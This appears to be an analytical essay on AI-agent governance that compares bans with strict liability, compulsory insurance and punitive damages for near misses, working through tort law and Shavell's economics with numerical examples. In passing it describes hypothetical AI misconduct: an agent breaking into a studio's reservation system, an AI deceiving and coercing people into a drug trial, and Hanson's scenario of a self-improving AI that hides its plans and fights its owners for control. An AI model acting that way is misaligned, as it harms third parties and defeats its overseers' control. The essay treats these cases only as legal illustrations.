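# Strict Liability and Mandatory Insurance as Alternatives to Banning Defined Kinds of AI Agent

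## What liability would replace, and the legal terms needed to judge it

Some scholars propose governing AI agents through strict liability and compulsory insurance instead of a ban. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that the money will be available. The approach appeals partly because legislators do not have to specify in advance which agents are too dangerous to allow, which is hard to do.

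An AI model in a chat window can show a programmer corrected code, which the programmer then decides whether to copy. The same model file can also be connected to the project's files and run in a loop that feeds each result back as the starting point for the next step. It can then edit the files, compile and test the program, and go back to make improvements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, draws this contrast and adds that many agents are existing models plus "scaffolding", meaning ordinary software that lets the model act. Such a system can run for a long time. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how American law applies to these models, reports that Anthropic described one of its 2025 models as capable of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding.

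A ban needs a definitional line, a statutory test that sorts AI systems into permitted and prohibited kinds before any harm occurs. A test based on the model would also ban chat products that use the same model. A test based on access to tools would ban a chatbot that looks up train times. A test based on human approval depends on how approval is defined, since a user who ticks "approve all" at the start has in some sense approved every step.

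*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of agents: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, change things in the outside world, and adjust their plans to the results. The third trait alone covers everything from an agent that needs confirmation for every action to one that needs none. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues think legislators left the term out deliberately because they wanted a broad definition of "AI system" that would still apply as designs changed.

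*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises laws of this type for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, which puts a heavily prompted chatbot and an agent that operates other software on one scale. It argues that the difference is structural. If that is right, legislators could draw the line at the connection to outside tools. But a developer's customer may make that connection long after the model's release, and most such connections are presumably harmless. Legislators could instead use the distinction that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) draws between goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, and solution autonomy, which is the agent's freedom to choose the means. This distinction explains well why agents surprise their users, but it is less useful as a statutory test because a chatbot that decides how to organise an essay also has some solution autonomy.

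The alternative drops the ban and lets companies build and deploy agents of any kind, provided they carry insurance. If an agent harms someone, the company pays damages, however careful it was. If the harm was small but could have been part of something far larger (a near miss), the court increases the award.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this package in *Foom Liability* (2023) as a compromise between people who disagree about how likely an AI is to improve itself rapidly and escape control. The law professor Gabriel Weil developed a legal version in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), which combines strict liability, extra damages for near misses, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Both proposals address advanced AI in general, with agents only as a part of it.

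### One accident under three rules

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes a case from Australia in which a man left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the studio's reservation software and removed someone who had a place. Suppose the agent also corrupts the booking records and the studio closes for a week. The owner loses $40,000, made up of $10,000 in database repairs and $30,000 in lost income. One company, the developer, trained the model. Another, the deployer, built a booking assistant on it and sells subscriptions. The owner has no contract with either, so the claim falls under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

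Under negligence, the owner must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, for example that the deployer never tested what its assistant does when a class is full. If both companies did everything that careful firms do, the owner bears the loss. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, stresses that this inquiry is usually narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip justified taking so large a car. Weil expects courts also to ignore whether a company should have released its AI system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care simply by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

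Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. The owner would argue that the booking assistant was defective because people can legitimately expect a booking assistant not to break into computers. US law has not settled whether software counts as a product, though a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot does. As Ramakrishnan points out, product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. If the intruder had been an experimental agent that the developer was running internally, the owner would again have to rely on negligence. The label "strict" is also a little misleading, because several of the tests for a defect are close to tests of whether the maker was careless.

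Under strict liability, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The standard examples are blasting and keeping pet tigers. If rubble hits a passer-by, the blaster pays, even after taking every precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon activities that stay highly risky despite reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, as the law stands, judges who think AI benefits society probably won't apply this rule to the companies that make it. The proposal therefore probably needs legislation. Existing drafts include the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

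Strict liability would shorten the studio owner's case considerably, but the owner would still have to prove causation, which has two parts. One is factual cause, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a human vandal had already wiped the booking records, for example, the agent's intrusion did not cause their loss. Negligence requires more, because the owner must show that the careless part of the conduct made the difference, and an assistant that had gone through the missing test might have broken in anyway.

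Scope of liability, or proximate cause, is the legal limit on which consequences of an act the defendant must pay for. A member who finds the studio shut might drive to a gym across town and crash on the way. The crash would not have happened without the agent, but a court would be very unlikely to make an AI company pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts take a broad view of which harms are foreseeable in AI cases, which would make defendants liable for more consequences.

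The owner might recover little or none of the $30,000 in lost income, even after proving carelessness, because US negligence law imposes a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan treats this as one of the main gaps in the present law. A strict liability statute would close the gap only if it listed lost income among the harms it covers.

Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Today a plaintiff generally has to prove malice or recklessness to get them. Weil would drop that requirement for near misses. The studio case may be a near miss, because an agent that breaks into a computer system to finish a trivial errand might, on some other errand, have broken into a hospital's. The extra sum would be hard to calculate.

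Finally, the defendant may not have the money. A two-person deployer with $15,000 in the bank is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The owner collects only $15,000 of the $40,000. The deployer would have lost the same $15,000 if its agent had wrecked twenty studios, so it has no financial reason to guard against the larger accident. Compulsory insurance addresses this up to the limit of what insurers will cover. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the ceiling of current policies at around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, calculated that at roughly $10 million per life this would cover 1,000 deaths but not 10,000. An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or so disruptive that no court would be left to order payment. Extra damages for near misses are meant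 to charge companies for that risk before the harm occurs, while they can still pay and courts can still enforce payment.

### Where a line can reappear

This scheme does not require a legislature to define a forbidden agent. But people still have to decide what the rule covers, and those decisions could bring back the problem of definition in four places.

**Who the rule covers.** Axios lists four parties: a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that a victim could potentially sue every company in such a chain. Strict liability would apply only to those whose own step was abnormally dangerous, and a court would judge the others by negligence. So the studio owner might sue the developer under one rule and the deployer under another. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law already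 makes a similar division. It treats the general-purpose model and the agent built on it as separate legal objects, and different companies may be responsible for them.

**Which activity or model it covers.** This question comes closest to recreating the problem of defining which agents to ban. Any rule or policy has a coverage trigger, the wording that decides which models, companies or events it applies to, and terms such as "advanced AI" or "frontier developer" need a cutoff. Restricting strict liability to dangerous capabilities may not solve this. Ramakrishnan considers a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them in simple code. Even if the first is abnormally dangerous, it isn't clear how a court should classify the other two. He thinks the only reasonable way is to weigh risk against justification,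 as negligence already does.

Legislators could do without the trigger by making all AI developers strictly liable for everything. But developers would then have to pay for harms like the theft in another of Ramakrishnan's examples, where a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue instead, in *Untangling AI Liability*, that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different liability rules, which would mean more boundaries to define.

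A badly drawn definition does less damage under strict liability than under a ban. If it covers a harmless agent, the agent stays on the market and its owner owes no damages, though the owner may have to pay for insurance. People harmed by a dangerous agent that the definition misses can still sue for negligence.

**Causation.** The studio is an easy case because the agent itself broke in. If it had only told the user how to break in, a court would have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the advice and how much to the user's action, which raises the chatbot-or-agent question again. Some harms are too indirect for any lawsuit to address. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes its model and so helps foreign competitors catch up. This puts pressure on a third company, which becomes less cautious and causes an accident. Weil concedes that no court could plausibly hold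 the first company liable, even though it contributed to the risk.

**How much a company owes or pays in premiums.** Under Hanson's scheme, the award rises with how many of eight listed conditions contributed to the harm. One condition is that the system was "agentic", so a court would have to decide whether the booking assistant was agentic, a decision a ban would also require. A mistake would do less damage than under a ban, because it would change the size of the bill but leave the product legal. Insurers would also have to do some sorting of systems. If required cover grows with dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, regulators must first estimate the most harm a system is likely to cause.

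### Deciding before deployment and deciding after harm

If legislators draw a clearly worded line before deployment, companies can read the statute and know whether they may sell an agent. But the line will prohibit some harmless agents and permit some harmful ones. A law against agents that run for more than an hour without human approval, for example, would stop one that tidies a library catalogue overnight but permit one that breaks into the fitness studio in four minutes. Developers could also get around the limit by making an agent pause at minute fifty-nine. A mistake in the law affects every system at once until the legislature amends it.

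A court that decides after harm has better information, because it can examine how a particular system failed. Weil relies on this when he compares juries with regulators, who must make similar estimates of risk earlier and with less information. But it leaves companies uncertain, because they must guess what a jury will later think of a product they are selling now. Juries will also make mistakes. Weil argues in the AXRP interview that rough awards are good enough if they match the risk on average and are not systematically too high or too low, because companies respond to the payment they expect. That seems right for harms on the scale of the studio's, but it doesn't help with a first accident so large that no trial follows.

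The proposal also relies partly on decisions made before any harm occurs. Weil wants legislation to settle the liability rules before the relevant cases arise. He accepts that compulsory insurance is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation, because a developer may not deploy if it can neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself. A reply on the online forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, describes first seeing the scheme as a near-total ban. Its writer later came to favour the scheme as a modest improvement on a pause or ban, with required cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. Much smaller requirements could also stop smaller firms from deploying. If the two-person deployer with $15,000 needed a $1 million policy before launch, whether the booking assistant went on sale could depend on what kind of agent an underwriter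 judged it to be.

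## What economic theory says about making AI companies pay for harm

A company that deploys a risky AI agent keeps the profit, while strangers bear part of the harm. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge the company for the harm. Weil would do this through liability rather than a tax, and he compares AI with climate change to explain why. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide fairly well in advance, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular source of emissions, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, he expects it to be hard to estimate in advance how much risk one laboratory's decision adds, but often possible to trace harm afterwards to a system and the companies behind it.

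### A supervised and an unsupervised agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that maintains software for a group of hospitals. It can pay engineers to approve each change, or it can let the agent make changes alone. Its yearly profit, before damages, is $6 million with the engineers and $8 million without them. A bad change could shut down equipment and injure patients, at a total cost of $100 million. The chance of this is 1% a year with the engineers and 5% without them.

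| | With engineers | Without engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages | $6.0m | $8.0m |
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 5% |
| Expected harm | $1.0m | $5.0m |
| Company keeps, if it can pay in full | $5.0m | $3.0m |
| Company keeps, if it can pay only $30m | $5.7m | $6.5m |

If the company never had to pay for harm, it would not use engineers. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million a year in damages without engineers and $1 million with them, so it hires them. A court would have to find that the company's agent caused the harm and estimate the harm in dollars, but nobody would have to define autonomy or classify the agent. The company also has a reason to look for designs that a legislature would not have thought of. For example, if engineers had to approve only changes to life-support equipment, and this version earned $7 million with a 1.5% risk, the company would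 keep $5.5 million after expected damages and prefer this version to the other two. A ban on agents that change software without approval could have made this version illegal.

A negligence rule can lead the company to make the same choice between the two original designs, but only if it expects courts to hold that reasonable care requires an engineer's approval. Courts would then have to decide what counts as approval, which is much the same question that a ban raises.

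The two rules also lead companies to undertake different amounts of an activity. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the incentives they create in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), leaving aside litigation costs and people's dislike of risk. Suppose a second hospital group offers the company a contract with the same risks, which would bring in only $600,000 a year with engineers. The expected harm is $1 million, so the contract would do more harm than good. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for accidents if it takes care, so it accepts. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $400,000, so it declines. Weil illustrates this gap in negligence with a road accident, after which no court asks whether the trip justified such a large car.

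With AI agents, the amount of activity means how many a company runs, for how long and on which tasks. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can treat the release of a dangerous model as careless in itself. He notes that courts usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention the economists' distinction between care and activity. He has also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers have all said that they took reasonable precautions. His argument seems good for the decision to release a model, but it is less convincing for the second hospital contract or the ten-thousandth copy of an agent, because a jury is unlikely to consider whether that particular copy was worth running.

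### When the company cannot pay

Now suppose the company has only $30 million to pay with, instead of $100 million. An accident costs it $30 million, no matter how many patients are injured. Its expected payment is $300,000 with engineers and $1.5 million without them, but dismissing them saves more than the $1.2 million difference. The break-even point is $50 million. A company with less than that picks the riskier agent, even though strict liability applies to it in full.

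Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved the general result. In his model, a party under strict liability takes no care if its assets are low enough, and above that point its care rises with its assets. It may also engage in too much risky activity. His example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The hospital company with $30 million would likewise accept the second contract, because $600,000 is more than the $300,000 it expects to pay.

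Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. If the hospital company has $45 million in assets, under strict liability it keeps $5.55 million with engineers and $5.75 million without, so it dismisses them. Under negligence, it hires them because doing so frees it from liability and lets it keep the full $6 million. Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. But Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the money available for damages, and the hospital example likewise holds the company's assets fixed. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. Most ways of supervising an agent cost money, so theory doesn't settle which rule is better for a company that an accident would bankrupt.

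Both rules can become weak when the possible harm is very large. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, the developer chooses the basic programme, because it can pay at most $5 billion in damages. Its total expected cost, including those damages, is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one.

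Ramakrishnan's figures only partly support his claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, because paying $50 million with no liability is cheaper than the $60 million it would otherwise face. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would keep the basic one and risk the lawsuit. In this example, negligence makes the developer take more care only if courts require less care than society should want.

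Compulsory insurance could make companies take account of harm that exceeds their assets. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that they would never have had to pay. Suppose the law requires the hospital company to carry $100 million of cover. If the insurer can see whether engineers approve the changes, it charges $1 million when they do and $5 million when they don't, so the company hires them. If the insurer can't see this, it charges $5 million either way, because it expects an insured company to go without engineers. The company then keeps $1 million if it hires them and $3 million if it doesn't, so it doesn't hire them.

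Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't. It can also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. For the problem of definition, this means the insurer needs its own test of what counts as supervision before it can vary premiums accordingly. It can revise a bad test when the policy is renewed, which is easier than amending a statute.

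### Liability compared with regulation

Instead of relying on liability, a legislature could order hospitals' suppliers to employ engineers. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

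*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows how a company's limited assets, its chance of escaping a lawsuit and a regulator's limited information interact. Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, y the company's assets and q the chance that victims sue. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)·h, the total of care and expected harm. Under liability the company instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and its assets. It therefore spends too little if victims might not sue or if it could not pay in full. A regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard that suits the average. The less dangerous companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little.

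Shavell's numerical example has companies that could do anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best single regulatory standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability does better than this standard if companies have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time. It also does better if companies have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, but regulation is better at $60,000 and 50%. In the first two cases, using both works better than liability alone. The regulator can then lower the standard to $70 or $76, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more than that.

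By the same formula, the hospital company hires engineers only if the chance of a lawsuit, multiplied by the amount it could pay, exceeds $50 million. It has $80 million in assets and a 60% chance of being sued, which comes to $48 million, so it doesn't hire them.

AI companies seem to know more about their agents than regulators do. Shavell's example of a risk that suits liability is cutting down a tree in one's back yard, since no regulator knows whether that tree will hit the neighbour's garage. An agent's developer knows how it trained the model, and the deployer knows what work the agent does. But both may be unsure how likely the agent is to misbehave. In an extended version of his model, Shavell found that regulation does better if the regulator knows of a danger that companies seriously underestimate. It is unclear whether AI regulators would know of such dangers. *Catastrophic Liability*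 (2025), which calls for more transparency and documentation, argues that AI development is so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to judge whether companies' safety measures work.

Whether a developer can pay for the harm its AI agent causes depends on how much harm there is. A large developer could compensate thousands of fitness studios for damaged booking records, but perhaps not the victims of an attack on a power grid.

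The chance that harm leads to a lawsuit also varies. A company that hosts an agent can keep logs of what the agent did, which makes some accidents easy to trace. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Economists have often treated defendants who escape detection and defendants who cannot pay as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. The distinction matters because compulsory insurance supplies money but does not help a victim find out whom to sue.

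Liability can cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator must check companies whether or not they ever cause an accident. Shavell (2012) adds that a negligence court can therefore examine behaviour in more detail than a regulator can. But each lawsuit is expensive, since it takes up lawyers, the parties' time and the courts. Strict liability reduces that expense because the court doesn't have to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Even so, if an agent overcharged a million people by $20 each, hardly any of them would find it worthwhile to sue alone.

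Liability therefore suits accidents that are traceable, large enough to justify a lawsuit and small enough for someone to pay for. Regulation works better for catastrophes and for harm that victims can't trace. Theory can't show what share of accidents with AI agents will fall into each group, because nobody has measured the relevant probabilities.

### When it matters whether the developer or the deployer pays

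The hospital company may have bought its model from a developer. Suppose the developer could retrain the model for $500,000 so that it rarely makes dangerous changes, lowering the risk without engineers from 5% to 1%. The deployer would have to spend $2 million on engineers to get the same reduction.

If both companies could pay for an accident and can write a contract that covers the retraining, the model is equally safe whichever one the law makes liable, and only the price changes. A liable developer retrains the model because retraining costs $500,000 and saves it $4 million in expected damages, and it charges the deployer more to cover the remaining risk. A liable deployer offers the developer between $500,000 and $2 million to retrain the model.

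Now suppose the deployer has only $10 million. Retraining would save it $400,000 in expected damages, which is less than retraining costs, so the deployer won't pay for it. If the developer is liable and solvent, retraining goes ahead. Whom victims can sue therefore matters a great deal here, and it also matters when one company can't check what the other does. A developer can require its customers to employ engineers, but it may not find out that the engineers approve everything without reading it. That is a reason to make the deployer liable, provided it has the money. If the deployer has no money and the developer can't check on it, making either liable works badly. Compulsory insurance for deployers might help, but only if an insurer can see more of what they do than the developer can.

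Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The protection would cover developers who opt into certification by private bodies that the government oversees. The two-party model supports this protection where customers can pay damages and control the danger. The protection would do harm where a customer who can't pay damages exploits a fault in the model that only the developer could repair, unless certification catches the fault.

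Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the developer should probably not pay. A university takes a copy of a model and carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He thinks courts would not hold the developer liable unless it had some reason to suspect the university would be careless, and that making the developer pay anyway could discourage it from supplying useful models. Responsibility for many accidents will be harder to assign. Lemley and Casey (2019) report in *Remedies for Robots* that people have already found it extremely difficult to divide the blame after an accident when designers and operators share responsibility, as with many self-driving cars.

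### Should liability fill gaps or sit at the centre?

Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a way to fill gaps until legislators pass regulation, and as a useful supplement after that. Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* as a reply, but both sides want some regulation and accept that tort law can't do much about election interference. Van der Merwe and colleagues also grant that courts adapt to new technology more easily than regulators do and may be harder for an industry to capture.

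The largest disagreement is about catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that damages cannot make a company careful about harm greater than its own value, which is Shavell's point about judgment-proof companies. Weil would charge for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in near misses. He concedes that this fails if companies can be confident that smaller accidents won't come first. It may also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. But an agent capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be capable enough to avoid smaller, revealing failures, so his concession seems important.

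Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that courts are slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle without creating new law. This is one reason Weil wants legislation to set the rules early. A statute could change companies' behaviour before anyone wins a case, provided it is clear about whom it covers. Otherwise, companies would have to wait for the courts to interpret it.

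Another objection is that companies may misjudge their own risks. Suppose the hospital company believes that its unsupervised agent has a 0.5% chance of an accident, when the true figure is 5%. It expects to keep $7.5 million and dismisses the engineers, even though it is strictly liable and could pay the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that the companies most eager to deploy would be those that most underestimate the danger, much as the highest bidder in an auction is the one who most overestimates the prize (the "winner's curse"). Weil answers that compulsory insurance requires a more cautious party, the insurer, to agree before deployment. That is a good answer if the insurer can judge the risk better than an overconfident developer.

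The two sides also disagree about benefits that companies can't charge for. Suppose the second hospital contract, worth $600,000 to the company, would also shorten waiting lists, a benefit worth $700,000 to people who pay the company nothing. The total benefit of $1.3 million would exceed the expected harm of $1 million, but a strictly liable company would still decline the contract, while a company liable only for negligence would accept it. Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise useful AI, a combination that Shavell has also defended. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change what a developer wants its model to do in a particular conversation. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses code or information about drug doses will make its model refuse too often, however large its grant. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular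 circumstances would correct this, and he doubts that any legislature could design one.

Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for cheap chatbots that give medical or technical advice to millions of people. It is weaker for agents that do commercial work, because their customers receive and pay for most of the benefit.

Weil claims that strict liability, by making companies pay for every accident, gives them a reason to invent better safety methods. Negligence and regulation largely lack this advantage because they enforce established practice, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. But liability may also discourage some research into risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that companies may avoid documenting dangers in case the records help a plaintiff prove negligence, and they suggest strict liability as one possible remedy. Ramakrishnan has since argued that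 it would be a partial remedy at most, because under strict liability, proof that the model caused the harm becomes even more damaging to the company, and evidence of fault can still increase the award.

He adds that a developer awaiting a ruinous judgment may take on even riskier projects, since it has little left to lose. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he also wrote a newspaper article calling tort law the best way to regulate AI, but by 2026 he considered regulation before deployment urgently necessary because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge.

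Shavell's model suggests that neither side should want to rely on a standard or on liability alone. Where companies can pay for most of the harm they might do, a light standard combined with liability works best. As the potential harm grows beyond their assets, the standard has to become stricter, until liability adds nothing. Weil's position then depends on whether insurance and near-miss damages can make companies pay for the largest risks.

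### Side effects on open models, market structure and location

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could reduce the release of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The two-party model explains why this might happen. A developer that gives its model away can't charge users for the risk, supervise them, or withdraw the model after an accident.

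Ramakrishnan points out that companies wanting to avoid lawsuits may also have a reason to release models for download, which is riskier than hosting them. A developer that hosts its model can log its use, but when an attacker uses a downloaded model, victims will often be unable to show which model it was. Releasing a model this way without good reason could count against the company under negligence, but not under strict liability. The net effect probably depends on how often investigators can identify the model. Ramakrishnan also stresses the benefits that would be lost if open release declined, since open models support independent safety research and help people defend their systems against attack. Weil is more willing to restrict open models. He thinks the indirect harms that lawsuits cannot address, such as a faster race between companies, may justify regulating these models directly.

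Kahn also expects that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' business. This again fits the two-party model. If a developer must pay for harm a hospital contractor causes with its AI model, and can't tell whether the contractor's engineers are careful, it may prefer to employ the engineers and serve the hospitals itself. That could make the agents safer, but it would leave fewer independent deployers. Contracts that let developers inspect a customer's work and recover damages from the customer could reduce this pressure, and the kind of protection Ball proposes would remove much of it. Some companies might instead put their riskiest agents in a subsidiary with almost no assets. A minimum insurance requirement would make this less attractive.

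Finally, development could move abroad. Weil accepts that tort law alone does not solve this problem. A treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced each other's judgments would help a good deal, but he thinks it may not be feasible. He also expects liability to work less well if governments take over the most powerful AI projects, though he notes that a takeover would weaken most regulation too. A foreign developer with no seizable assets in the United States is in effect judgment-proof there, however rich it is at home. US courts can more easily reach its American customers, so making deployers liable would preserve some of the incentive to prevent harm, as long as the deployers have assets or insurance.

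## Punitive damages for harm that did not happen

Nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so a company that cares only about its own balance sheet can largely ignore the risk of one. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the developer. US regulatory agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so with eight billion people alive, the risk has an expected cost to the world of about $80 billion.

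Weil wants courts to "pull forward" that cost into cases small enough for someone to pay. His standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. Ordinary damages can compensate them for these injuries. But the company that deployed the system presumably thought it was honest, and couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. A system with larger goals might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do much more damage. Weil would make the company pay for that risk as well as the injuries.

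### Hanson's formula

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *Foom Liability* by starting from one particular catastrophe. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden, runaway growth in ability. In Hanson's version, developers set a system to improve itself, and it finds a huge improvement that nobody else knows about. It becomes an agent with wide-ranging aims, its values change, and its owners notice nothing until it is too strong to stop. Because so many things have to go wrong in this story, Hanson expects many more events in which only some of them do. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or take control of itself but lack the ability to do worldwide damage. If owners had to pay more the closer the miss, they would work to prevent all these events, including the worst. His formula is:

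D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner owes, H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was agentic
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
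- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Hanson leaves M and F open to negotiation. If M and H are both $1 million and F is 2, the awards are as follows.

| Conditions that contributed | Total award | Extra damages per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4m | $3 |
| 2 | $8m | $7 |
| 3 | $16m | $15 |
| 4 | $32m | $31 |
| 8 | $512m | $511 |

Suppose a jury has found that three conditions were met, but the parties still disagree about whether the system was agentic, and $16 million in damages depends on the answer. The company's lawyers will argue that a user approved the plan at the start, and the victim's lawyers will argue that nobody approved the step that caused the damage. Legislators would have the same argument over a ban, but here a court settles it using the system's records, and a company that loses can pay and continue operating. However, the company may not learn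 how much it owes until years after it decided to deploy the system.

Legislators could make the definition matter less by choosing a smaller F. If F is 1.1, a finding that the system was agentic adds only 10% to the award. But the award in a case that meets all eight conditions is then about twice M + H, instead of 256 times, and most of the extra penalty for a close miss disappears.

Other items on the list besides "agentic" are also difficult. A system that fights its owners for control is almost certainly agentic too, so the same behaviour counts twice. The condition about negligent monitoring brings back the inquiry into reasonable care that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The fixed sum M can also be far larger than the loss in a small case. With M at $1 million, the fitness studio's $40,000 loss would produce an award of $2.08 million on the single finding that the booking assistant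 was agentic. Legislators would probably want a much smaller M, but unless M is substantial, the company would pay almost nothing for an alarming event that did little damage.

Hanson reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worries much more than Hanson about runaway AI, thinks the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide. In 2024 Hanson added that most of the money should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims. This seems sensible, because someone who stands to collect $32 million for a $1 million injury has little reason to avoid it.

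### Weil's formula

Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula struck him as fairly arbitrary. It gives the conditions equal weight, and some of them are matters of degree, since a system can be partly self-improving. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expects much of it to remain. His own formula starts from the size of the risk:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N, which is unrelated to Hanson's N, is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, calculated as the sum of each possible catastrophe's size multiplied by its probability. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, the payment for the injury that did happen. CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the uninsurable risk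 falls, relative to the fall in the plaintiff's kind of injury, when the company takes precautions against that injury. EA is the average of this elasticity across all compensable harms.

Weil's simplest example is a system whose deployment carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, so N is one-millionth of that, or $80 billion. Suppose the clinical trial injured 100 patients, each of whom lost $100,000, and that the elasticities are all equal. Each patient then receives 1% of N, or $800 million, in punitive damages. The company owes eight times the $10 billion ceiling on current insurance policies, so it probably can't pay for the near miss either.

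Weil's reply to van der Merwe and colleagues gives an example with a smaller risk, in which the jury finds a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. N is then $2 billion, and each of the 100 patients receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. A large developer could pay these damages.

N also depends on the limit of insurance coverage. Weil suggested on AXRP that courts assume a low limit unless a company proves a higher one. A company that could show a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary damages for harm up to that amount, and only larger harms would count in calculating punitive damages.

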